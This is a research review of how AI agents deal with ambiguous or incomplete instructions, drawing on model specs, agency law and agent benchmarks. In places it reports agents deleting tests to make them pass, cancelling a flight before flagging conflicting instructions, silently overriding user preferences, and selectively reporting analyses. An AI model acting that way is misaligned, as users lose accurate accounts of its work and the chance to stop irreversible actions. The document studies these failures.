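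OpenAI's approach to gaps in a request seems to have changed little. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found the order of authority between OpenAI, developers and users essentially unchanged. Models should still follow both the letter and the spirit of an instruction. If a question is ambiguous, they should cover the possible readings when they can, and otherwise ask for clarification or offer a safer alternative where needed.

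A model sometimes fills a gap in a task from its memory of earlier conversations. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, reports that under new guidance the model should distinguish what a user said from what it inferred, and should not turn a one-off request into a lasting preference. If a user once asked for prices in dollars, for example, the model should not assume that every later report needs them. An inferred preference also may not override an explicit instruction from the same person. In unclear, sensitive or high-stakes cases, the model should disclose its assumption or ask.

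OpenAI's example for such cases is an agent that pays invoices automatically but asks before paying one with changed bank details. Weighing the harms also strongly favours asking. If paying a fraudster is 1,000 times as bad as asking a question, asking is better whenever the chance of fraud exceeds 0.1%. Mowshowitz criticises many of the new examples for being this easy, since they give a model little help with difficult cases.

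Nobody could previously override the rule that models should limit side effects and tell users about them, but users can now override it explicitly. A user might, for instance, tell an agent to clear a folder without listing the files first. This change could matter for agents, but the practical difference may be small because users could already authorise many side effects under the old version.

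The new version also limits how far a model may go in working out what a user wants. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". If a user might regret sending an angry email, the model can point this out, but it should not treat its prediction as the user's decision. Similarly, a system working on Erdős Problem 728 may suspect that Erdős wanted a limit on a and b, but it should tell its user if it adds one.

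These are descriptions of intended behaviour. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI acknowledges its models do not yet fully follow the document.

### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic's equivalent document relies more on judgement than on rules. *Claude's new constitution* argues that specific rules make a model more predictable and easier to test, but can work badly in situations their writers did not foresee. Anthropic keeps absolute rules for a few especially dangerous behaviours and otherwise explains its reasons, so that the model can apply them to new cases.

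Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks Claude to interpret instructions "neither too literally nor too liberally" and to pay attention to underlying goals and unstated standards. If a user asks for a shorter version of a letter, removing one word would be too literal, and dropping the letter's main request because the rest reads better without it would be too liberal.

This standard covers which reading to choose, but offers little guidance on when to mention the choice. The constitution's guidance on long tasks comes closer to weighing the drawbacks of asking against those of proceeding without an answer. Anthropic recognises that waiting for a person can waste a lot of time, and suggests that Claude find a way to ask someone while it keeps working, or make its choices clear and easy to reverse. Anthropic adds that a pause is most likely to be worth the delay just before a destructive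 action.

Anthropic also warns Claude against motivated reasoning when it meets an obstacle, particularly towards a conclusion that would let it finish some version of the task. The warning applies to convenient readings, such as deciding that "make the tests pass" allows deleting a test. Anthropic would rather have Claude report that it cannot do the task as specified. The cost comparison does not guard against this, because an agent that has talked itself into the convenient reading will also give it a low q.

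### Human agents and ambiguous orders

Courts have long dealt with a similar problem. In law, an agent acts on behalf of another person, the principal. When the principal's instructions are ambiguous and the agent chooses the wrong reading, a court may have to decide who bears the loss.

The leading English case is *Ireland v Livingston*, which the House of Lords decided in 1872. Livingston had ordered 500 tons of sugar from agents in Mauritius, up to a maximum price, adding that 50 tons more or less did not matter if it helped them find a suitable ship. The agents could buy only about 400 tons within the price limit, and shipped them. Livingston refused the sugar, arguing that he had ordered a single cargo of roughly 500 tons. The agents had understood the order to allow more than one shipment.

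The Lords decided in favour of the agents. If an order can reasonably be read in two ways and the agent acts on one of them in good faith, the principal cannot reject the result on the ground that they meant the other. The person who wrote the unclear order bears the loss, which gives principals a reason to write clearly.

A letter between Mauritius and England took weeks at the time, so the price of sugar could have changed before a reply came. By 1983, when the Court of Appeal decided *European Asian Bank v Punjab and Sind Bank*, asking had become much easier. That case concerned a letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay against specified documents. Lord Justice Robert Goff explained that anyone relying on their own reading of an ambiguous instruction must have acted reasonably in all the circumstances. If the ambiguity is obvious from the document itself, the agent may well need to ask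 the principal before acting, especially with modern communications and if there is time. Easier communication meant a lower c, so a reasonable agent would ask more often.

American law is clearer about an agent who knows what the principal meant. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, an agent must interpret instructions in line with any meaning the agent knows the principal intended. If the agent doesn't know the intended meaning, the test is how a reasonable person in the agent's position would understand the instruction. A human assistant who knew that a client wanted the capped version of Problem 728 could not defend the answer a = n by pointing to the wording.

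These rules do not apply directly to AI systems, because the *Restatement* treats a computer program as a tool of the person using it, not as a legal agent. A user whose files an AI system has deleted would need another legal basis for a claim, such as the contract with the provider. "Good faith" is also hard to establish for a model, because an honest misreading and a convenient one can produce the same output. It is easier to check whether a reading was reasonable, since other people can look at the request and its context.

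Agency law can help people design AI agents. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) point out that lawyers and computer scientists both recognise that instructions are incomplete. They compare the legal idea of implied authority, which lets an agent do what the principal would want but hasn't spelled out, with attempts to make AI systems follow people's values when the stated objectives are imperfect. But they argue that computer scientists have paid too little attention to loyalty, disclosure and the interests of third parties.

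### Where costs, company rules and law diverge

The three approaches often lead to the same action, though for different reasons.

| Situation | Cost comparison | OpenAI and Anthropic | Agency law |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small gap that is unlikely to matter | Choose silently | Avoid trivial questions | A reasonable reading is enough |
| An obvious gap before an irreversible action, with the user available | Ask | Ask | Ask |
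| An obvious gap in work that is easy to redo, with the user available | Usually state the choice | Usually state the choice | The agent may still need to ask |
| An important gap, with the user out of reach | Find a reversible option or wait | Find a reversible option or wait | A reasonable reading may be enough |

The third row shows a real difference. In *European Asian Bank*, the duty to ask depended on how obvious the ambiguity was and whether there was time, so an agent who guessed and said so could still have acted unreasonably. When an AI system can redo an analysis in a minute, a strict duty to ask would waste the user's time. A human agent's work is usually more expensive to repeat, which may be why lawyers have had less reason to treat a stated guess as a separate option.

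In the last row, the law is less demanding than the companies. *Ireland v Livingston* protected agents who could not easily consult their principal, even though shipping the sugar was hard to undo. That is a sensible way to divide a loss between two parties afterwards, but a poor guide for a system deciding what to do, because showing that its reading of "large" was reasonable does not help a user who has lost the wrong files.

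The approaches also differ on whose losses count. The formula measures the user's losses, and includes a third party's only if the designer adds them to L. In the airline test, upgrading a basic economy ticket to change the flight looks like a good result if L covers only the customer's losses. If the airline is the principal, L also has to include what the airline loses when the upgrade defeats its rule, which strengthens the case for asking first.

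## What makes a clarifying question useful

A clarifying question is useful only if the answer helps with the task. *ClarEval* (2026), a test of coding agents, includes a request to "organize" a list. GPT-5 Coder asked whether that meant sorting and, if so, in ascending or descending order, which covered all the missing information. Qwen2.5-Coder first asked how the items were structured and what to do with their ID numbers, and took three turns to reach the sorting order. CodeLlama-70B asked nothing and sorted the list by ID in ascending order.

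### Choosing the question

An agent can choose a question by listing the remaining interpretations of the task and finding the question whose answer would narrow them down the most. It should also check that the user can answer the question and that it can't find the answer itself with its files and tools.

When an agent works through a tool, the tool's inputs make up much of what it might need to ask about. In *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, Suri, Mathur and colleagues choose questions by looking at these inputs and the values each can take. For example, a tool for deleting files might need a minimum file size and a setting for whether to include subfolders, and the agent could ask about either if the request doesn't specify it.

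Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, measure how far a question narrows the readings. Like Nahum and colleagues' test for ambiguity, their formula uses entropy, H, but applies it to the user's possible goals:

I(G; A | Q, x) = E_A[H(G | x) − H(G | x, Q, A)].

Here G is the user's goal, x is the conversation so far, Q is the question and A is the answer. E_A is the average over possible answers, weighted by their probability. The result is the expected information gain, which is how much the answer should reduce the agent's uncertainty.

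Suppose a user asks an agent to delete the large files in a folder. The agent assigns equal probability to "large" meaning over 1 GB and over 5 GB, and an 80% probability to the user wanting subfolders included. The request then has four possible readings. If the two choices are independent, the readings have probabilities of 40%, 40%, 10% and 10%, and an entropy of 1.72 bits.

| Question | Average entropy after the answer | Information gain |
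|---|---|---|
| Does "large" mean over 1 GB or over 5 GB? | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Should I include subfolders? | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Do you want only files over 5 GB, and no subfolders? | 1.25 | 0.47 |
| Shall I start now? | 1.72 | 0 |

The threshold question is the most useful of these if the user can answer it. But if the user would reply "I'm not sure" half the time, regardless of which reading is right, its gain falls to 0.50 and the question about subfolders becomes more useful.

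Readings that lead to the same result should count as one. If the subfolders hold no file over 1 GB, asking about them is pointless, even though that question has a gain of 0.72 in the table. Information gain also doesn't measure how much harm a wrong guess could do, so the agent still has to weigh that harm against the burden of asking.

Because no agent can list every goal a user might have, Deng and colleagues trained a small model to ask questions whose answers made the user's true goal more probable. They paired it with five agents on simulated customer-service tasks, where it asked 1.2 questions per task and raised the average success rate from 23.6% to 27.3%. An untrained model almost five times as large asked 2.6 questions per task, and the success rate fell slightly, to 23.0%.

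Success rose by 5.4 points on 50 airline tasks but by only 1.4 points on 115 retail tasks, and the overall average gives both groups the same weight. If every task counts equally, the average gain is about 2.6 points.

### Looking before asking

Many experiments on clarification use programming tasks, because automated tests can show whether the agent solved the problem. Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *AMBIG-SWE*, started with SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real problem reports from software projects. They had GPT-4o rewrite each report as a short summary without the important details, and then tested six models in three settings:

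- **Full:** the agent received the original report.
- **Hidden:** the agent received only the summary.
- **Interaction:** the agent received the summary and could question a simulated user, a language model that held the full report.

The simulated user replied "I don't have that information" when it had no answer. In the interaction setting, the prompt required agents to ask questions, because they almost never asked any without that instruction.

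Asking questions raised every model's success rate, by up to 74% compared with the summary alone. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with the full report. The figure was up to 80% for Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5, 59% for DeepSeek-V2 and 54% for Llama 3.1 70B.

Asking more questions did not necessarily bring in more information. Qwen 3 Coder asked roughly six questions per report and Claude Sonnet 4 roughly four, but they gained almost the same amount of information, measured by how much the answers changed the content of the task description. Claude Sonnet 4 explored the code first and asked about what it could not find there, while Qwen 3 Coder asked straight away, including about details it could have found in the code.

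The simulated user also knew which files needed changing. Qwen 3 Coder solved 52% of problems when it asked for these locations and 55% when it did not, partly because it often searched the code again after being told. DeepSeek-V2, a weaker coding model, solved 13% with the locations and 5% without them. The models chose when to ask, so some of these differences may reflect how hard the problems were. Still, the results suggest that a question that helps one agent can be useless to another.

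Detecting gaps and writing code may also work better as separate jobs. In *Ask or Assume*, Edwards and Schuster (2026) split them between agents running Claude Sonnet 4.5, which solved 69.4% of an underspecified version of SWE-Bench Verified, compared with 61.2% for a single agent. The separate agents asked little on simple tasks and more on complex ones. The split may have helped because the coding agent could concentrate on the code, whereas Matsnev's agents also had to rate their doubts about each request.

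But on a different set of coding tasks, *CONTRA* (2026) found that Edwards and Schuster's method often missed necessary questions. CONTRA's own method collects a wide range of possible questions and keeps those whose answers would change what the code does. With at most five questions per task, it struck the best balance between asking necessary questions and avoiding unnecessary ones on all four models tested, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

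### Asking for what the user knows

A question about an important gap is useless if the user can't answer it. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied how much missing details matter and whether users can supply them. They removed different kinds of information from software problem reports and gave 700 of the resulting versions to a coding agent. Its success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%.

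Information about the error, such as the error message, was most strongly linked with success. Details of how to implement the fix came next, ahead of a description of what the program should do instead. This ranking is tentative because the margins of error overlap.

The researchers then compared questions that users could answer with those they could not. They counted a question as answerable if the full report contained the answer and the shortened one did not. Answerable questions, such as "Which Python version?", tended to ask for something specific that the user could see or do. Unanswerable ones included "What is the optimal version?" and questions about the program's internal workings.

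One report described unwanted spaces in a PDF. GPT-5 asked, among other things, whether the spaces were explicit or came from "TeX glue", a detail of the typesetting software that few users would recognise. CLARITI, a small model trained to ask about important details that users can supply, asked for screenshots, a short example and the software versions.

The table shows how often the coding agent succeeded on 250 shortened reports after different models had asked the questions.

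| Source of the questions | Questions per report | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 0 | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 nano | 5.2 | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| CLARITI | 3.0 | 36.8% |
| No questions, but the full report | 0 | 41.6% |

CLARITI solved only three more problems than GPT-5, so the main difference is that it asked 41% fewer questions. Both scored about 37% for how answerable their questions were, but 26% of CLARITI's questions were about the error, compared with 10% of GPT-5's. CLARITI may have needed fewer questions because it asked about more important subjects.

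The 37% score may be too low for real users, because someone who reports a bug can often run the program again and find a detail missing from the original report.

### Which gaps matter in longer tasks

*LHAW* tests agents on longer tasks, including office work, programming and tasks that combine several online tools. Its researchers removed one or two pieces of information from each task description, of four kinds:

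- **Goal:** what to produce, as in "Write the summary."
- **Constraint:** a limit, threshold or rule, as in "Book a reasonable flight."
- **Input:** which file or data to use, as in "Use the latest dataset."
- **Context:** background needed to understand the request, as in "Send the report to the team."

The researchers then ran agents on each version several times and sorted the versions by outcome. A version is outcome-critical if every run fails, divergent if some runs succeed but the outcomes vary, and benign if every run reaches the same successful outcome. Of the 285 versions in the final set, 121 are outcome-critical, 94 are divergent and 70 are benign.

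The researchers tried to exclude versions in which removing a detail had created a different but complete task. For example, "Find me all users" is a clear request even if the original was for only users aged 18 to 34, and an agent that returns every user has completed it.

This method does not depend on a model's judgment of whether a request is ambiguous, but its results do depend on which agents run the tasks. A gap that is outcome-critical for one agent may be benign for a better agent that finds the missing detail in the files.

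On the 100 tasks that use online tools, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 47% of the incomplete versions without asking questions and 78% when it could question a simulated user. A task counted as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded. The researchers had selected tasks that Opus and two other models could solve in their original form, so Opus had solved all of the original versions.

When a constraint was missing, being able to ask raised the share of tasks solved from 37% to 78%. When context was missing, Opus solved 92% whether or not it could ask, although this group seems to have contained only about a dozen tasks. Asking about a constraint, such as a threshold, may therefore be more useful than asking about background that the agent can work out.

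Vague wording can be harder for agents than a missing detail. The 285 versions leave information out, but in a separate test the researchers replaced the information with phrases such as "the file" or "an appropriate color". Agents often made confident but wrong assumptions about these phrases, and sometimes noticed a complete omission more easily. The main results may therefore understate how often vague terms mislead agents.

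### Asking too much

Unnecessary questions waste the user's time and can also make the agent perform worse. When Deng and colleagues raised the limit on questions in their customer-service tasks, average success rose from about 15% to over 21%, then levelled off or fell. They suggest that extra exchanges distract the agent with irrelevant information. In the study by Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, success also levelled off as the number of questions grew, and users could answer a smaller share of them.

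Telling an agent to ask more does not teach it when to ask. *AMBIG-SWE* tested three prompts, from a neutral reminder to a strong warning that success depended on asking about anything unclear. The table shows how often four of the models asked questions, with the rate for incomplete reports before the slash and the rate for complete ones after it.

| Model | Neutral prompt | Moderate encouragement | Strong encouragement |
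|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% / 8% | 58% / 10% | 82% / 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19% / 0% | 91% / 24% | 90% / 36% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% / 46% | 91% / 95% | 94% / 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

Strong encouragement to ask questions made Claude Sonnet 4 better at telling the two kinds of report apart. Claude Sonnet 3.5 did best with moderate encouragement, because the stronger prompt only added unnecessary questions. Llama asked about almost everything when encouraged, and Qwen never asked.

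A later generation of models showed similar differences. On *LHAW*'s online-tool tasks, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 percentage points from asking, but GPT-5.2 gained less than half as much per question. The researchers also had a language model look for faults in every run where an agent asked a question.

| Model | Asked too much | Asked too little | Misread an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
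| GPT-5.2 | 38% | 21% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22% | 25% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15% | 25% | 13% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12% | 27% | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8% | 31% | 8% |

Models that asked too much also tended to misread more answers, perhaps because they received more of them. GPT-5.2 still asked too little in about a fifth of these runs, so an agent that asks many questions can miss the important one. The table leaves out runs with no questions, so it understates how often models asked too little.

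The most common fault was poor wording, often because an agent packed several questions into one. Sending questions together spares the user repeated interruptions, but the user should be able to answer each one separately.

Agents adjust their questioning when they know how busy the user is. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told either that the user was sitting with it and waiting to help, or that the user was a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure. The table shows the number of questions over 300 runs and how much asking improved the average score for partial progress.

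| What the agent knew about the user | Questions | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Busy executive | 124 | 16.7 points |
| Nothing | 186 | 23.3 points |
| Waiting to help | 266 | 25.6 points |

Going from the first row to the second took 62 more questions and added 6.6 points, but the next 80 questions added only 2.3. Those 80 might still be worthwhile for a user who is waiting to help, but probably not for the executive.

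### Acting and holding back

A test that rewards only questions favours agents that ask about everything, and one that rewards only finished work favours agents that never ask. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems with 263 pairs of tasks. In one task of each pair, the agent has what it needs and should act. The other task differs in one way that makes acting wrong, such as a missing value or a conflict between instructions, so the agent should ask or refuse.

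An agent passes a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly. An agent that always acts or always asks scores zero. One that ignores the task and chooses at random, acting with probability p and asking otherwise, passes p(1 − p) of the pairs on average, which is never more than 25%.

The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs. The best score was 69% on pairs with a missing value and 53% on pairs with an ambiguous action. On average, the models were right on 80.6% of the tasks that called for action and 59.1% of those that called for holding back.

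Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%, almost the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the two models had different strengths. Gemini was right on 90.5% of the tasks that called for action and 65.4% of the others, while Opus was right on 76.5% and 79.0%, respectively. A company choosing between them would need to know whether a needless delay or an unwanted action would harm it more.

Agents should be most careful before actions that change something, but Liu and colleagues found no sign that they are. Models correctly held back on 58.5% of tasks that involved such actions and 61.8% of those where the user wanted only information. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other, by which point a question could no longer save the original booking.

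In tasks where the problem emerged during the work, 74% of the failures to hold back happened after a tool had already shown the agent the relevant evidence, so looking for more information would not have prevented most of them.

The scoring doesn't count an agent as holding back if it picks a sensible value and tells the user about it. Such an agent fails the task, even if the user wanted only information and could easily have corrected the choice.

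### Simulated users

The main weakness of this evidence is that simulated users answer at once, consistently and with the information ready. *AMBIG-SWE* acknowledges that its simulated user may be more cooperative than a real one. A real user may be in a meeting, misremember a detail or change their mind. The busy executive in *LHAW* existed only as a note in the prompt, and the researchers assigned no penalty for taking up the user's time.

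These experiments also remove details from complete descriptions, so a correct answer always exists. This is like working with a user who left something out to save effort, but not with one who asks for "a reasonable sample size" because they want the agent to choose. In *LHAW*, the simulated user gives information only about the removed details and responds to other questions, even sensible ones, by telling the agent to use its own judgement.

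Gaps may also be harder to notice in real requests. *AMBIG-SWE* compared its summaries with incomplete reports written by real users and found that the real ones contained more code, error messages and links, which could easily lead an agent to think they were complete.

SWE-Interact, a test from Scale Labs, comes closer to an ordinary conversation. Its simulated user starts with a vague request, reveals requirements gradually, and comments on the work along the way. The best models solve about half of the tasks when they get all the instructions at once, but only a quarter when they work with the simulated user. Poor questions may explain part of the drop, but the user also adds new constraints, which would make the work harder even for an agent that asked good questions.

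Less reliable answers could cancel out the benefit of asking. In the earlier example of deleting large files from a drive with no backup, asking is no better than guessing if the user gives the wrong threshold a fifth of the time.

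## Stating the choice, and testing whether agents do

When an agent can't get a reliable answer from the user, it can make a choice itself and state that choice in a note. How much this helps depends on what the note contains and whether the user reads it in time to change anything.

### What a useful disclosure contains

Suppose a user gives an agent the delivery times of ten orders and asks it to "remove the outliers and report the average". The times are 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 12 and 36 days. "Outlier" is vague, and statisticians have several rules for making it exact. Some of these rules use the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the numbers are. Another uses the interquartile range, which is the width of the middle half of the numbers.

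| An outlier is a value that lies | Orders removed | Mean of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| more than 3 standard deviations from the mean | None | 8.0 days |
| more than 2 standard deviations from the mean | 36 days | 4.9 days |
| more than 1.5 interquartile ranges outside the middle half | 12 and 36 days | 4.0 days |

The choice of rule can double the answer. The limit of 3 standard deviations could not have removed anything, because no number in a list of ten can be that far from the mean.

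A poor reply would be:

> After removing outliers, the average delivery time is 4.0 days.

Adding "using standard statistical assumptions" would make the reply longer without telling the user anything. A better reply would be:

> The average delivery time is 4.0 days. You didn't define "outliers", so I used a common rule (1.5 interquartile ranges), which left out the orders that took 12 and 36 days. Leaving out only the 36-day order gives 4.9 days, and keeping all ten gives 8.0. If both late deliveries really happened and you want to know what customers experienced, I should keep them.

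This reply identifies the phrase that left the choice open, the value the agent chose, and why. It also shows what another value would change and how to switch. The alternative results are especially useful, because a user who knows nothing about interquartile ranges can still see that 4.0 and 8.0 are very different. Stating the reason helps too, because the user can see that "a common rule" is a weak reason to discard a delivery that really took 36 days.

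A disclosure for Erdős Problem 728 could be just as short: "Without an upper limit on a and b the problem is trivial, so this proof requires both to be at most (1 − ε)n." A mathematician could then judge the proof's significance without reading the Lean code.

An agent that tried several rules before settling on one should disclose that as well. If its note names only the final rule, readers can't tell whether the agent chose it from several defensible rules because it gave the most welcome result. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), AI agents with different personas analysed the same data and often reported opposing conclusions that matched their personas' beliefs. On an immigration dataset that 42 human teams had also analysed, the agents reproduced 72% of the gap between researchers with different ideologies. The paper attributes the problem mostly to selective reporting of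 defensible analyses, rather than to flawed analyses.

### Before the work, in the result or side by side

Stating a choice before the work starts lets the user correct it before the agent has spent hours on the task or deleted anything. In OpenAI's example of the London trip, the model does this by listing its assumptions in one message. But the agent has to know about the choice in advance, and it can't tell whether the outlier rule will matter until it opens the file of delivery times.

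*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found that many assumptions arise at points nobody can predict during planning. The study tested Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. The aquarium charged different prices on different days, so the agent had to choose which to use. It also had to decide whether the family lived in Washington State, and its choice seemed to depend on the website's layout. The aquarium's site had a tick box for residents, and the agent consistently assumed that the family lived elsewhere. A children's museum listed all its prices on one page, and there the agent assumed the family were residents. Only two of the 12 participants noticed the residency assumption in the aquarium task.

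When an agent reports a result, it can calculate what each alternative would have changed and put the figures next to the answer. If the action is irreversible, however, this comes too late for the user to change it. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this limit in its standard for when an agent may act. Each claim the action relies on must meet one of three conditions: the agent has seen that it holds, the user has confirmed it, or the agent tells the user about it while the action can still be undone. If two bookings match the name a user gave, an agent that cancels one and then mentions the other meets the standard only if it can restore the cancelled booking.

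Making an action reversible doesn't guarantee that the agent will mention it. Zhao and colleagues gave 13 agents a tool for undoing their actions. Agents that had previously held back acted more often, but 11 of the 12 that acted told the user about the doubt in at most half of those runs. So moving large files to a holding folder instead of deleting them protects the user only if the agent also reports what it moved.

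Side-by-side answers suit a single choice with a few options, such as whether to report SPY's trading volume in dollars or shares. They become unwieldy as choices accumulate, since five choices with two options each give 32 possible answers. Each answer also needs a label. *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (2026) argues that seeing several perspectives is not enough unless the model makes clear which decisions lead to each one.

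On a long task, an agent can state the choices it foresees in one message at the start, record the others as they arise, and show alternative results for the one or two choices that changed the answer most.

### How research agents handle incomplete questions

*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents state their assumptions without being told to. Its test, UNDERSPEC-DR, evaluates deep research agents, which search the web over many steps and write long reports.

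To find out what people leave out, they collected queries over two weeks from three junior researchers who were using an agent called DR Tulu in their own work. When an answer was unsatisfactory, the researcher rewrote the query and tried again. This produced 203 pairs of first and final queries. In 176 of them, the final query contained information that the first one lacked, mostly of three kinds:

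- **Scope**, such as a period, place or population (45% of the 176 pairs).
- **Terminology**, meaning the precise name of a concept or thing (37%).
- **Preferences**, such as criteria or a format for the answer (33%).

About a fifth of the pairs lacked more than one kind.

Wen and colleagues then had GPT-5.4 mini remove the same kinds of detail from questions in three existing test sets, and checked the results by hand. Some versions lost one kind of detail, and the fully underspecified versions lost every kind in the question. To test whether the rewriting was realistic, they also applied it to the researchers' final queries and asked GPT-4o to tell the results from the first queries that people had written. GPT-4o was right 58% of the time in one run and 54% in another, little better than guessing.

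The study tested DR Tulu, Tongyi DeepResearch, and GPT-5.4 with DR Tulu's tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored how well each answer met the needs stated in the complete question. On the ResearchQA test set, full underspecification lowered the average score from 0.79 to 0.29 for DR Tulu, from 0.84 to 0.33 for Tongyi, and from 0.61 to 0.22 for GPT-5.4. In the two agents whose citations the study checked, the cited sources still supported the claims about as often as before, so users could not tell from the quality of the citations that a report had answered a different question.

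A language model sorted the responses into three groups. "Ask" means the agent asked for clarification instead of answering. "Assume" means it recognised a gap, stated an assumption and answered. "Unaware" means it answered without any sign that it had noticed the gap. The model's labels agreed closely with human labels on a sample of 192 responses. The table shows the rates for fully underspecified questions.

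| Agent | Test set | Ask | Assume | Unaware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | ResearchQA | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% |
| DR Tulu | ScholarQA-Bench | 1.0% | 12.9% | 86.1% |
| DR Tulu | DeepResearch Bench | 1.0% | 51.0% | 48.0% |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | ResearchQA | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | ScholarQA-Bench | 12.9% | 13.9% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | DeepResearch Bench | 12.6% | 32.6% | 54.7% |
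| Tongyi | ResearchQA | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% |
| Tongyi | ScholarQA-Bench | 0.5% | 15.5% | 84.0% |
| Tongyi | DeepResearch Bench | 2.0% | 18.0% | 80.0% |

When a question lacked only one kind of detail, no agent asked in more than 9.5% of runs on any test set. Agents stated their assumptions much more often on some test sets than on others, so a single average would be a poor guide to what a user should expect. These rates may also be too high, because the classification used the agents' recorded reasoning as well as their final answers, and users may never see an assumption that appears only in the reasoning.

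### Why stated assumptions went with worse answers

The four conditions were three single omissions and full underspecification. In three of them, the runs with stated assumptions lost more quality than the unaware runs. Wen and colleagues suggest that the gaps the agents missed may have been mild enough for them to guess a plausible reading, while the gaps they noticed left more doubt about what the user wanted.

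Two of their examples fit this explanation. One question was about how methotrexate works in "moderate-to-severe" atopic dermatitis, a skin condition. Without the severity, DR Tulu's answer still got a perfect score, because the obvious reading was also the intended one. The other question was about temperature and the trapping nets of *Duddingtonia flagrans*, a fungus that catches worms. When the question mentioned only "a fungus", DR Tulu stated that it was interpreting the nets in two different systems and discussed both, and its score fell from 0.75 to 0.25.

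The fungus example also suggests that covering two readings may itself have lowered the score, because it leaves less room for the one the user intended. The mix of runs could also have affected the result, because the comparison pools agents and test sets with very different rates of stated assumptions.

Researchers could separate these explanations by running the same question many times and comparing only that question's "assume" and "unaware" runs. If the difference disappeared, harder questions would be the likely cause. They could also have an agent finish its answer before adding a list of assumptions, so that the list couldn't affect the answer.

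None of this shows that users are better off when agents don't state their assumptions, because the scoring gives no credit for a note that lets the user correct the answer. In another example, the mention of the operation was removed from a question about treating bleeding after a tonsil operation, and the answer was mostly about bleeding in the lungs. A surgeon who read "I assumed you meant bleeding in the lungs" at the top could have corrected the question in seconds. If agents do notice the harder gaps more often, a stated assumption is also a useful sign that an answer needs checking.

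### Agents with conflicting instructions

An agent may also say nothing about its choice when it has been given both possible values. Some agents use a memory of the user's habits and preferences along with skill files, in which a developer sets out procedures. In *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents*, Pandey (2026) made the two conflict in 52 scenarios. In one, the memory recorded that the user deployed software to one server address, the skill file required another, and the user asked the agent only to "initiate the deployment process".

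Three open-weight models completed 1,383 runs. In 887 of these, they resolved the conflict by calling a tool, and in 876 of those (98.8%) they produced no text. In 89.0% of all runs, the model disclosed nothing about the conflict. It mentioned the conflict or justified its choice in 5.1%, and stopped to ask in 5.9%.

The few disclosures could be helpful. In one run, Llama-3.1-8B summarised an error in the structured format that the skill file required. It then noted that the user preferred plain language and added an explanation in that style.

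In some runs, Pandey added an instruction that skill files always take priority. GPT-OSS-20B, which made nearly all the requests for clarification, then stopped to ask in 11 of its 53 text responses, down from 31 of 79. The agent had less reason to ask once a rule had settled the conflict, but the user still needed to know that it had overridden their preference.

The 98.8% figure is weak evidence of how agents report on finished work, because it covers only text that accompanied a tool call in a single-exchange test. In ordinary use, an agent receives the tool's result and usually writes a closing message, where it could still disclose the choice. The 506 responses that contained text are a closer comparison, and 70% of those disclosed nothing. The 70% figure may be slightly too high, because Pandey identified disclosures by matching words and could have missed unusual phrasings.

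Agents may be less likely to mention a choice when a term is vague than when two values conflict. An agent that reads two different server addresses has both in its context, but a request to remove outliers doesn't list the possible rules for identifying them, so the agent has to think of an alternative before it can mention one.

Newer products differ widely in a related kind of disclosure. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) describes a test that compares what coding agents changed on disk with what they told the user. In some tasks, the user insisted on something that the project's documentation contradicted. Claude Code, Opus 5, Fable 5 and Kimi K3 never went along with the user without mentioning the contradiction in six replies each, while Codex did so in all six. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in three of six replies in Google's Gemini CLI and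 in all six in OpenCode, another program for running coding agents. A disclosure test should therefore be run on the product people use, including the software around the model.

### Pairing tasks with and without the value

To tell whether an agent discloses a choice because it matters, a test needs tasks where there is nothing to disclose. For the delivery times, evaluators could use three versions:

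- **Exact:** "Remove orders that took more than 10 days and report the mean", with the original ten times.
- **Vague, and the choice matters:** "Remove the outliers and report the average", with the same times.
- **Vague, but the choice is harmless:** the same vague request, with 6 and 7 days in place of 12 and 36. All three rules then remove nothing, and the mean and the median are both 4.5 days.

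A good agent would disclose its rule in the second version and say little or nothing about it in the others. An agent that always adds a paragraph about outliers would score very well if the test contained only the second version.

*A Reliability Test for Ambiguous Instructions*, a proposal without experimental results, recommends a similar set of three: an ambiguous instruction, the same instruction with the missing information added, and a clear control task. It also recommends scoring how the agent chose to respond before scoring the answer, so that a lucky guess doesn't count as good judgement. Unlike in AGENTABSTAIN, stating an assumption must be able to earn full marks.

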